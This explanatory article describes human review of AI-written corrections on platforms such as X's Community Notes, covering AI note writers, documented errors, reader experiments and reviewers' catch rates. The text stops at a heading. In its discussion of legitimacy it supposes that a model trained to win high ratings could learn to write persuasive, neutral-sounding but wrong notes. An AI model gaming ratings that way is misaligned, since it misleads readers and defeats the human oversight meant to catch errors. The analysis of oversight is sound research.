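# Human review of AI-written corrections of online misinformation

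## What does human review of an AI-written correction consist of?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, now write many of the short texts that warn social media users that a post is false or leaves out something important. In human review, a person can block, change or approve the text before readers see it. That person may be an editor at a fact-checking charity, the owner of a bot, or one of tens of thousands of volunteers, and the work differs a good deal between these roles.

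A correction is a short public text that identifies a post as false or lacking context and gives evidence. On X, formerly Twitter, a correction appears as a "note" under the post. According to X's developer documentation, a note can have up to 280 characters and must include a link to a source and a label marking the post as misleading or not. A fact-check is a longer correction written by professionals. In MBZUAI's *New agentic framework tests whether AI can write fact-checking articles*, an account of research at a university in Abu Dhabi, fact-checkers wanted an article to explain the claim, where it came from, how the evidence bears on it and why it was worth checking. A note is too short for most of that, so anyone checking whether it is right will usually have to open the link and work out the reasoning.

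A draft here is a correction that a language model has written and no human has yet approved. A reviewer is anyone who can decide to stop, change or release it.

### From newsrooms to crowds to models

Professional fact-checking existed before social media platforms began using it. PolitiFact, one of the best-known American outlets, started in 2007 to check claims in the presidential race and expanded to Congress and the White House in 2009, according to iMEdD Lab. Social media companies later relied on such organisations to flag false content. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports that the companies then began to move away from them, citing limited capacity, alleged political bias and falling public trust.

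Twitter opened a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021 to a small group of American users, whose notes appeared only on a separate site. In November 2022 the company renamed it Community Notes and began to put the best-rated notes directly under posts. This chronology comes from *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by the think tank R Street. Volunteers propose notes, and other volunteers, the raters, mark each one helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The general public sees a note only if it gains helpful status ("Currently Rated Helpful"). A bridging algorithm awards that status, favouring notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. TikTok and YouTube have tried versions of the scheme, and Meta replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with its own Community Notes. The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide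 American vote since that change, according to Mantzarlis (2026), *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*.

AI models first joined Community Notes as writers. On 1 July 2025 X announced that outsiders could build AI note writers, automated accounts that can propose notes, and promised that humans would remain in charge (The Week, *A new era for fact checking on social media*, 2025). X admitted the first such account on 2 September 2025, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's engineers. On 5 February 2026 the company added collaborative notes, which a model drafts and then revises after raters suggest changes. By June 2026 X's own AI writer produced about half of the notes that gained helpful status.

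### How a model writes a correction

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe one AI note writer in enough detail to follow each step of its process. They ran it on X for three months, from November 2025 to January 2026, and it published 1,614 notes.

The program first fetches a post that users have flagged as possibly misleading, along with its time of posting, any images and whatever it quotes or replies to. One model, Grok-4-fast, then searches the web and X for evidence, with instructions to look for sources from across the political spectrum. A second model, GPT-5-mini, uses the post and the evidence to judge whether a note is warranted. The program wrote no note in 29.0% of cases because the post seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and in another 6.9% because there was too little evidence. For the rest, GPT-5-mini writes a note and cites its sources. Automatic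 checks then test whether the links work, whether the note is short enough, and whether a scoring model supplied by X rates it as free of opinion and relevant to the post's point. The program then submits the note to the raters without anyone reading it first. Li and Bakker kept the search separate from the writing partly so that a person could later audit how the program had found and used its evidence.

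X's own system, the Community Writer, follows the same outline with more automated steps. Two versions of Grok each produce up to three candidate notes, and further models, which the engineers call rejectors, discard those that raters seem unlikely to approve. Miller and colleagues' figures for four weeks of June 2026 add up to drafts on some 240,000 posts (counting second attempts and revisions) and submissions on about 40,000. Software therefore discarded roughly five drafts in six before any volunteer saw them. It also withdrew some submitted notes after as few as three ratings. Volunteers at X review only the notes that pass this filter, which selects them by predicting how raters will judge them.

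### Where people come in

People can influence this process before the model starts. AI note writers on X must choose posts from lists that X compiles from users' requests for a note and from weaker signals, such as people asking Grok under a post whether it is true. The shortest list includes only posts with several explicit requests and averaged 428 posts a day in June 2026. The longest includes posts with at least one weaker signal and averaged more than 24,000. Ordinary users therefore have considerable influence over which posts AI note writers can address, but no say over the wording of the notes. A request also does not guarantee a note. Chuai, Zhang and Wang, in *Request a Note* (2025), found that human note writers neglected the political posts that requesters emphasised, and that only 12% of posts got a note from a top contributor in response to a request.

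The most familiar kind of reviewer approves a finished draft. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours, built a bot that looks for note requests about US elections and uses several models to sort the requests, draft notes and check one another's work. She approves every submission herself before raters see it because the bot is new and "sometimes a bit janky" (DiResta, 2026, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*). Professional organisations write the same step into policy. At the British charity Full Fact, humans write all the fact-checks and at least two senior colleagues review each one. In *How we use AI in our editorial work*, Full Fact also promises that at least one human will review anything produced with the help of AI before publication, a lower minimum that covers a wider range of material.

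Raters decide as a group, and no single rater can block a note. In autumn 2025, one AI note writer said that an incident involving US immigration officers in September 2025 happened "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and another called the sitting president a private citizen. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that raters approved neither note. A note needs about ten ratings before it can gain helpful status. Each rater contributes a click and, if they like, a few ready-made tags giving reasons, and they don't have to open the source first.

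Collaborative notes let the same volunteers improve a draft as well as judge it. At launch, only contributors with "top writer" status, earned by writing notes that others found helpful, could start one, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). Grok writes a draft at their request. Volunteers cannot edit the text themselves, but they can rate it and suggest changes. After at least five ratings, the scoring program can run. The system then decides whether to revise the note, based on whether the story has changed, whether any suggestions should be adopted and whether a new version would differ enough to be worthwhile. The note locks after two weeks without a change. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, counted 19,146 versions of such notes and 211,850 ratings and suggestions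 on them by early May 2026.

The last stage of review is handling complaints. Someone who disagrees with a note on their post can ask X for additional review, and anyone can report a note that seems to break the platform's rules. According to X's help page, its staff cannot edit notes. Fact-checking organisations have an older equivalent, the corrections policy that the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), the profession's standards body, requires its signatories to publish.

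### Before publication, after it, or never

An editor, a bot's operator or a crowd of raters reviews a correction before it is published, and if they do nothing, the draft stays out of public view. Someone who handles complaints reviews a correction after it is published, and if nobody challenges it, it stays up. When reviewers are short of time, the first arrangement keeps useful corrections from readers, while the second leaves wrong corrections in place.

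On X, review before publication doesn't fully keep a draft note from the public, because raters have to see the draft to rate it and can copy it. In October 2025, an AI note writer proposed a note on an MSNBC clip of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston, claiming that the footage was from 2017 when it was new. The note never gained approval, but screenshots of it circulated, Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on it, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The bot later posted a correction. By the system's own measure, the review had worked, because the public never saw the note under the clip. CJR quotes an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, who could not remember an earlier case of a false note spreading before raters had finished reviewing it.

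Neither arrangement covers chatbot replies. A user who types "@grok is this true?" under a post gets a public answer that no reviewer has seen and none will routinely check. A Grok model also drafts X's collaborative notes, but a crowd of raters reviews those. People can review chatbot replies on a small scale. The Philippine news site Rappler has a chatbot called Rai, which draws only on the site's own archive. The person in charge of Rai keeps it in a single monitored chat room and reviews every response, according to an October 2025 newsletter of the International Fact-Checking Network.

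### Why people stay in the chain

The most obvious reason for human review is accuracy. Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed 29 fact-checkers from IFCN member organisations, who worried about invented sources, bias, missing local context and text that reads well but misleads. Many said AI should assist but not publish notes without human oversight. Fact-checkers have an interest in that conclusion, because crowds and models are taking over work that platforms used to give them. But many of the interviewees use AI tools every day and were describing faults they had met in their own work.

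Human review may also give corrections public legitimacy. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) argues that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, regardless of who or what drafts them. On this view, a model can write any number of notes, provided that a varied group of humans alone decides which ones appear. Three of the paper's authors work on Community Notes at X, and the paper argues for the design without testing it. DiResta, who does not work at X, similarly thinks that a crowd's correction can seem credible to people who distrust official institutions and would dismiss a professional fact-check.

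A person wronged by a false correction should also be able to find out who is responsible for it. Full Fact publishes under its own name. On X, the raters are anonymous or pseudonymous, and the company states that notes do not represent its viewpoint. In June 2026, R Street wrote that X had not documented who operated the AI accounts. Who operated them became known in the autumn, when X's engineers published their paper and code. DiResta (2026), writing with two journalists in *Briefing*, reports that six accounts running X's own software contributed more than 90% of all AI-written notes in September. Human raters still had to approve each note before it appeared, but outsiders had not known that X, which says the notes do not represent its viewpoint, was the author of most of the AI-written ones.

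These reasons do not all call for the same kind of reviewer. For accuracy, the best reviewer is someone with the time and knowledge to open the sources and test them. For legitimacy, at least among people who distrust experts, a large and politically mixed group is better, though most of its members will spend very little time on each note. For answerability, a single editor is enough, provided that readers know the editor's name. Li and colleagues recognise that accuracy and legitimacy can conflict, because a model trained to win high ratings could learn to write notes that are persuasive, neutral in tone and wrong.

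Crowd review can also block a note that an editor could publish. After the 2026 mayoral election in Los Angeles, influencers on X alleged that officials had rigged the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt, citing a screenshot of the Associated Press results page taken in the middle of an update. The Associated Press, the governor of California and law enforcement officials disputed the story, and professional fact-checkers quickly wrote about it. Human and AI writers both submitted notes, but none cleared the rating process. A newsroom editor could have published any sound note within minutes, but the crowd's rules require agreement across political camps, and there was none on this subject.

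Some arrangements use different reviewers in sequence. With DiResta's bot, an identifiable person checks each draft and can hold it back before a crowd judges it. Bozkurt and colleagues propose a larger version in which AI sorts the claims, volunteers handle the simpler ones, and professionals investigate those where an error would do the most harm. Their proposal is based on interviews, not a trial. DiResta has already encountered one drawback of reviewing in sequence, which is that the raters may not pass a good draft even after she has approved it.

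## What mistakes do AI-written corrections contain, and what do they do to readers?

Reviewers can notice some mistakes by reading a draft next to the post. To notice others, they have to open the source, trace a picture to its origin or research the claim from the start. A volunteer who spends thirty seconds on a note may well notice that it answers the wrong question, but is unlikely to notice that it misstates Czech law.

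### What it takes to notice a mistake

Some drafts get a detail right but don't address the main claim. The screenshot behind the Los Angeles election rumour seemed to show that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found that the Associated Press feed had added votes for his group of candidates sixty seconds after another group, and that he gained 21,870 votes over the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. X's collaborative note on the original viral post stated that results "show a batch where Spencer Pratt received no additional votes while others did", and cited NBC News and Wikipedia. This described the screenshot accurately but would have confirmed the rumour for anyone who read it. The model later revised the note. A reviewer can catch this mistake by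 asking what the poster wants people to conclude and whether the note addresses it.

*GITSEARCH* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to avoid such misses. Before searching the web, the program uses a model to list what is missing, vague or disputed in the post and in any notes that volunteers have already proposed. Even so, one of the paper's example notes arguably has the same fault. A post of 15 July 2025 accused Democrats of having voted for the government to publish child sexual abuse material. The program's note said that the Epstein Files Transparency Act, a law on releasing records about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, prohibits the release of such material, and it cited a congressional record from September and a news article from November. The accusation may well have been false, but the post was about a vote that had already taken place, and a text from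 September can't show what members were voting on in July.

A program can also correct something that nobody asserted, such as a joke, a wish or an opinion. On 16 July 2025 somebody posted the single word "FIRED." about Jerome Powell, the head of the US central bank. One volunteer pointed out that the poster was replying to a call for Powell's resignation and was only expressing a wish. Singh and colleagues' program wrote that Powell had not been fired, on the grounds that rumours of his dismissal were circulating and readers would take the post as news. That is defensible, but the program's answer to another post is harder to defend. The poster asked whether the commentator Tucker Carlson hadn't said that "this" did not exist, referring to a document that the program never found. The program guessed that "this" meant *moharebeh*, an offence in Iranian law, and wrote that Carlson had never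 denied the existence of *moharebeh*. A reviewer who didn't open the thread and work out what the poster meant could confirm every sentence of that note and approve it, even though it was worthless.

Raters' most common complaint about AI notes is that they are unnecessary, according to R Street. The developer of an early AI note writer gave his bot a filter for rhetorical and sarcastic posts, and came to think this check should come at the start of the process (Young, in *World's First AI Community Note*).

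Faults in the sources take longer to find, because the reviewer has to follow the link. Language models sometimes make up web addresses, so Young's bot opens each cited page and has a model compare the text with the note. Such a check might catch a YouTube address ending in "FortDodgeRally2015", which is in the list of references that Singh and colleagues' program gathered for another note. The address looks invented, because YouTube identifies videos by an 11-character code. The program left it out of the final note.

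A link can also work and support the note but lead to an unreliable source. When NewsGuard asked chatbots how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te, Microsoft's Copilot cited an AmigoNews.net article about eight million signatures. The article exists, but the site belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls.

Singh and colleagues examined how common these faults are by having two people with research experience check notes on 100 political posts, 50 each. The evaluators compared notes from a model with ordinary web search, notes from the GitSearch program, and human-written notes that X's raters had found helpful. Both AI systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025.

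| Fault (percentage of notes) | Ordinary web search | GitSearch | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Source missing or inaccessible | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Source does not support the note | 11 | 9 | 13 |
| Not relevant to the misleading claim | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| Necessary context missing | 35 | 13 | 31 |

When the AI systems used ordinary web search, only 4% of their notes contained a factual error, but 20% had a source that the evaluators couldn't find or open, and 35% left out necessary context. A reviewer who checks only whether a note is true will therefore miss most of the faults in such drafts. The human-written notes had many faults too. But the figures probably understate the AI systems' faults, because the systems searched the web after the event, when better evidence was available, and because Singh and colleagues left out posts whose notes depended on pictures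 or video.

AI-written corrections can also rely on outdated evidence. The source may be genuine and may have been right when it was written. The AI notes that treated Donald Trump as a former president in September 2025 are an extreme case. DiResta describes a milder case in which Grok, in the first hours of the Los Angeles rumour, called the result anomalous and acknowledged that the data might be incomplete. It contradicted the rumour only after corrections had appeared online. A model that searches the web in those first hours mostly finds what people are already posting, which may be the rumour itself. The reviewer has to check the date of the evidence against the latest developments, and check again if hours pass before publication.

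Checking pictures and video takes other skills, such as finding the earliest copy of an image. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Grok repeatedly identified an altered photograph of Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping as authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the same picture, and Copilot answered that it had too little evidence. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) reported that Google's AI summaries had got at least ten misleading clips wrong, some supposedly from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. The note on the Boston "No Kings" protest made the opposite mistake by dating new footage to 2017.

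A wrong verdict can take the most work to find, because the draft may look normal. Journalists received an answer from the chatbot Perplexity that surrogacy was illegal in the Czech Republic, where no law regulates it (Tech Brew (2025)). A reviewer must know the law or look it up to catch that mistake. Claims that something has never happened are even harder to check. In July 2025 an X user reported that Grok had found no record of Trump ever using the word "enigma", which mattered because the word appeared in a letter to Epstein that Trump denied writing. Singh and colleagues' program found that he had used it twice at a rally in 2015 and in two of his books. To refute such a claim, a reviewer has to find a record that the model missed, and failing to find one doesn't prove the claim true.

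### How often models are wrong

Error rates vary a good deal with the task. The test closest to writing corrections is in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), which gave GPT-5.1 live web search and had it judge 132 political headlines, half of them true. One version was restricted to left-leaning news outlets and another to right-leaning ones. Depending on the version and the experiment, the model labelled 85% to 91% of false headlines correctly and 80% to 91% of true ones. The rest include headlines it called unverifiable as well as those it got wrong.

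The conditions favoured the model because it could often look up the answer. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and He and colleagues told the model to cite such sites where possible. However, OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, and newer models may do better.

In one test, older models rated political claims much more accurately when they had existing fact-checks to draw on. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from early 2025 or before on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. Each model could choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it lacked enough information. The score, macro F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight, so a model can't do well by getting only the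 common ratings right. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 without search or supplied summaries. Web search added 0.50 to the score of GPT-4o, which linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers. The Gemini models scored lower with search than without it, and hardly ever cited a page. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, including the verdicts, the best score rose to 0.90.

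Choosing between six ratings is harder than deciding whether a post needs a note, so the low scores overstate the problem for Community Notes. The difference between the conditions is more informative, because it shows that these models could usually reach the right verdict when given good evidence and failed mainly when they didn't have it. No fact-check exists yet for a new rumour, and DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news. Even an existing fact-check doesn't guarantee a right answer. Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots gave false information about fake content both before and after the charity published articles on it.

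Audits of ordinary chatbots report higher failure rates, though they count different things. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers to questions about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In October 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged that four AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of cases (DW). But the journalists also graded sourcing and context, and broadcasters have some interest in showing that chatbots handle news badly. A long answer also has more room for errors than a 280-character note.

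NewsGuard's audits test chatbots on known falsehoods. Chatbots repeated the falsehood in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero (The Decoder). By then they had gained web search, which gave them access to sites that spread false stories. Later results are better, although they cover a narrower range of topics. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time, while seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint experiment with NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly contradicted false stories from foreign states, but the AI summaries above search results did so less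 reliably.

A program that writes corrections is often right to decline to answer, though some of these audits count declining as a failure. If it writes nothing, as Li and Bakker's note writer often did, readers are no worse off. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested models that are now old and found that the smaller ones declined less often and were less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, declined only about 10% of claims and got 63% right.

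Models have most trouble with stories that are still changing, although a correction is most useful while a story is new. In the broadcasters' study, assistants had particular trouble with fast-moving news such as Trump's trade war, timelines with many actors, and topics that required separating fact from opinion (Tech Brew). They also gave outdated answers about who led European countries and who was pope. Singh and colleagues used a second model to grade their program's notes. Scores were lowest when a post referred vaguely to something outside itself and highest when it made an explicit claim that somebody could look up. Notes on the oldest posts in the test also scored higher for helpfulness than notes on more recent ones.

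NewsGuard's test is made up of falsehoods, so its figures can show how often a model repeats or misses them. They can't show how often a model would call a true statement false, an error that matters a great deal when AI writes corrections.

### What a wrong correction does to readers

A chatbot's wrong answer misleads the person who asked, but a wrong correction appears next to somebody else's statement and gives every reader a reason to disbelieve it. If the statement was true, those readers would have been better off without the correction. They also have less reason to look further, because a correction implies that someone has already checked. A mistaken warning can reduce trust in accurate content, which He and colleagues call the "tainted truth effect". They also point to earlier research in which language models sounded certain even when they were wrong.

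This happened to MSNBC with the "No Kings" note, which was written by a bot with a good record. Indicator, a news site, counted 174 of the bot's notes that had gained helpful status, compared with 105 for the most successful human.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment on how readers respond to AI fact-checks. They used ChatGPT 3.5 as it was in early 2023, so its error rates are out of date. The 2,159 American participants were matched to the population by gender, age, race, education and party. All of them saw the same 40 real political headlines, half true and half false, with equal numbers in each half favourable to Democrats and Republicans. About half the participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and the others said whether they would share it. Some saw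 the headlines alone, some saw ChatGPT's assessment under each one, some could click to see it, and some saw a human-written fact-check.

ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines (90%) as false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, confirming three, calling four false and expressing doubt about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data and counts "unsure" as wrong, reports an overall accuracy of 52%.

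DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. People who saw all of ChatGPT's assessments scored 4.5 percentage points lower than people who saw none, a difference that could be due to chance. Human-written fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. When people were asked about sharing instead of belief, the gain was 9 points.

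ChatGPT's assessments changed what people believed and were willing to share, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by about 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9. People also became 11 points more willing to share the three true headlines that it had confirmed. Among participants who could choose whether to see an assessment, those who opened one were more willing to share both true and false headlines. Because they chose for themselves, it is unclear whether the assessments caused this difference.

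This experiment shows that correct and definite fact-checks help readers, and that a mixture of right, wrong and hesitant ones may not. People often cite it as evidence that humans write better fact-checks than machines, which it can't show. One of the researchers wrote the human fact-checks, knowing which headlines were true. Each opened with a plain verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT often hedged. The team also added the human-written condition a year later, at the request of the journal's reviewers, and did not tell participants that a human was the author.

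Experiments by He and colleagues come close to repeating the ChatGPT 3.5 study with a newer model, although the design differs. The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, questioned the GPT-5.1 chatbot about each, and rated them again. When the chatbot's verdicts were correct, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second, and trust in false headlines fell by 0.78 and 0.85. An accurate model can therefore improve readers' judgment, which ChatGPT 3.5 had failed to do.

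Wrong verdicts still did harm. When the chatbot called a true headline false, trust in it fell by 0.96 and 1.02 points, about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. Calling a false headline true did less harm, raising trust by 0.45 and 0.27 points. These figures compare each person's ratings before and after, with no control group that rated twice without seeing the chatbot, and the model probably made its mistakes on harder headlines. But both experiments, which used models developed three years apart, found that people lose trust in true news when a model wrongly rejects it.

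Studies disagree about how a chatbot's uncertainty affects readers. In 2023, readers believed false headlines more when ChatGPT was unsure about them, but in He and colleagues' experiments, readers trusted false headlines less when the chatbot called them unverifiable. For true headlines, that label lowered trust in one experiment and raised it slightly in the other. Wording may explain some of the difference between the studies, since ChatGPT often began by saying that a story was possible, while the newer chatbot opened with a one-word verdict. Reviewers therefore can't assume that a hedged draft is harmless.

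How much damage a program does also depends on what share of the posts it examines are true. ChatGPT 3.5 called 90% of false headlines false, but also 20% of true ones. At those rates, if half of 100 headlines are true, a model gives 45 deserved "false" verdicts and 10 undeserved ones. If 90 are true, it gives 9 deserved and 18 undeserved. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but the same arithmetic applies to them. AI note writers on X work from lists of posts that users have questioned, which presumably contain more falsehoods than the average feed. But the longest list is based on weaker signals than the shortest. As programs work through more of it, a larger share of their drafts will probably dispute something true, unless the programs or their reviewers reject more drafts.

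## Do reviewers catch the model's mistakes or defer to it?

A reviewer can err by approving a bad draft or rejecting a good one. The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that a reviewer stops or repairs, and the false rejection rate is the share of good drafts that the reviewer stops. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who rejected every draft would catch every mistake. Over-reliance, or following a model's answer when it is wrong, lowers the catch rate.

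### How many mistakes get through

Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. Wrong drafts that get through make up e(1 − c) of all drafts, and good drafts that get through make up (1 − e)(1 − f). The share of published corrections that are wrong is therefore:

e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong (e = 10%) and the reviewer rejects 5% of the good ones, which is 45 out of 900. With a catch rate of 35%, the reviewer lets through 65 wrong drafts and 855 good ones, so 7.1% of the published corrections are wrong. With a catch rate of 80%, 20 wrong drafts get through and the share falls to 2.3%. These numbers are illustrative, but people in experiments have had catch rates close to both. The formula assumes the reviewer withholds every wrong draft they catch; repairing some and publishing them would lower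 the share slightly.

Review makes published corrections more accurate only if the catch rate is higher than the false rejection rate. A reviewer who rejected drafts at random would publish fewer corrections, but 10% of them would still be wrong.

The balance changes when errors become rare. The table keeps the false rejection rate at 5%.

| Drafts that are wrong | Catch rate | Published corrections that are wrong | Good drafts rejected for each wrong one stopped |
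|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 7.1% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 80% | 2.3% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 35% | 0.7% | 14 |
| 1% | 80% | 0.2% | 6 |

If only 1% of drafts are wrong, even a poor reviewer publishes few mistakes, but now rejects about 50 good drafts to stop three or four bad ones. A wrong correction probably does more harm than a missing one, so losing some good drafts is acceptable, but losing about 14 for each bad one stopped is harder to defend. The reviewer may also catch a smaller share of mistakes when they are this rare, since a person who has just approved 99 sound drafts has little reason to expect a mistake in the next.

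### Judging claims with a model's help

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on this, which used an early model, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The researchers asked 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a collection whose writers had used Wikipedia to compose statements that would fool other people. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, the third instead saw a short ChatGPT explanation that included a verdict, and the fourth saw both. The fifth saw two explanations side by side, which the researchers had told ChatGPT to write, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT worked from the same passages and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

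On average, the explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, about as much as the passages did (73%). People took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanations, compared with 2.5 minutes with the passages. But the results differed greatly between the claims that ChatGPT had got right and those it had got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
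|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Passages | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Explanation | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Passages and explanation | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Explanations for and against | 0.73 | 0.56 |

People did worse than chance when the explanation was wrong, and worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they don't seem to have hesitated over the mistakes. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

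When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. One claim said, in flowery language, that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, but its explanation said he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx.

If we treat these participants as reviewers of ChatGPT's verdicts, their catch rate was 35% and their false rejection rate was 13%. According to the formula, their review would have cut the share of wrong verdicts only from 22% to about 17%.

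Showing people the passages along with the explanation did not clearly help. When the explanation was wrong, accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.43, which could be chance, and stayed below the 0.54 accuracy of people who saw the passages without any verdict. The low accuracy is surprising because people who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim and mostly said they relied on the passages. They may have read the passages with the answer already in mind, but groups of 16 are too small to confirm this.

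Showing arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but it also made correct explanations less helpful, because ChatGPT could argue convincingly for false claims. For example, it argued that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager, although he was fifth according to the passages.

A larger experiment measured the effects of explanations and sources separately. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight hard yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers used GPT-4o to prepare answers from a fictional AI system called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

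| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to follow a right answer and less likely to follow a wrong one. Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers were the ones that sounded plausible. We can therefore infer little about reviewers in general from how often people agreed with wrong answers overall. The differences between the rows are more informative.

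Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and only 45 clicked links in all four tasks that had them. When the model's answer was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, although careful people may also be more likely to click. Some participants treated the absence of links as a warning, but raters on X can't use that cue because every note there must have a link. The links in the experiment were also real and mostly accurate, unlike many of the links in AI-written notes.

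Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. Here too, people agreed with these less often than with the consistent ones, but they still agreed 70% of the time, compared with 83%. The answer about Brazil, for example, was yes, but the explanation gave the country 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, which is just under half.

### An experiment closer to a reviewer's job

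Neither experiment asked people whether a text was fit to publish. A more recent one came closer. It first came out as Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), *Show me the evidence*, and also appears in Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis. The researchers told 208 crowdworkers to imagine they were about to release assessments of claims. For each of eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, participants saw an AI system's verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage. They could use the verdict or choose to do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim and could open two evidence documents on the same screen with a click.

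Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, which gives a catch rate of 64% and a false rejection rate of 27%. They caught far more mistakes than participants in the other two experiments, but also held back more good verdicts. If 10% of drafts were wrong, reviewers like these would cut the share of published corrections that were wrong to about 5%, but they would withhold around 240 of every 900 good drafts, at least until somebody did the extra research.

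The obvious explanation is that the evidence was easy to reach, though the experiment can't show that the evidence made the difference because no group had to decide without it. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, only three people opened none, and participants named evidence more often than anything else as the basis for their decisions. Participants also had a cautious option that didn't commit them to the opposite verdict, and the system displayed a certainty below 50% for half the claims, which would make most people hesitate. They used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

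The three groups in Warren and colleagues' study used wrong verdicts at similar rates, although the researchers had expected the type of explanation to matter. The rate was 39% in the group given reasons for the verdict, 32% in the group given reasons for the system's uncertainty and 36% in the group given no reasons, and the differences could be chance. But only 55% to 57% of participants who received an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those who didn't. People seem to have read the explanation in place of some of the evidence. That did no measurable harm in this study, where the explanations quoted or summarised specific parts of the evidence. Si and colleagues' results suggest that it can do harm when the explanation is just a persuasive paragraph.

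Unlike reviewers of real notes, the participants also didn't have to decide whether to trust each source, which made their task easier. The researchers removed the sources' names and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Several participants tried to guess the sources anyway, and some took statistics as a sign of quality, though statistics alone are a poor guide to whether a source is trustworthy.

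### What people overlook, and why

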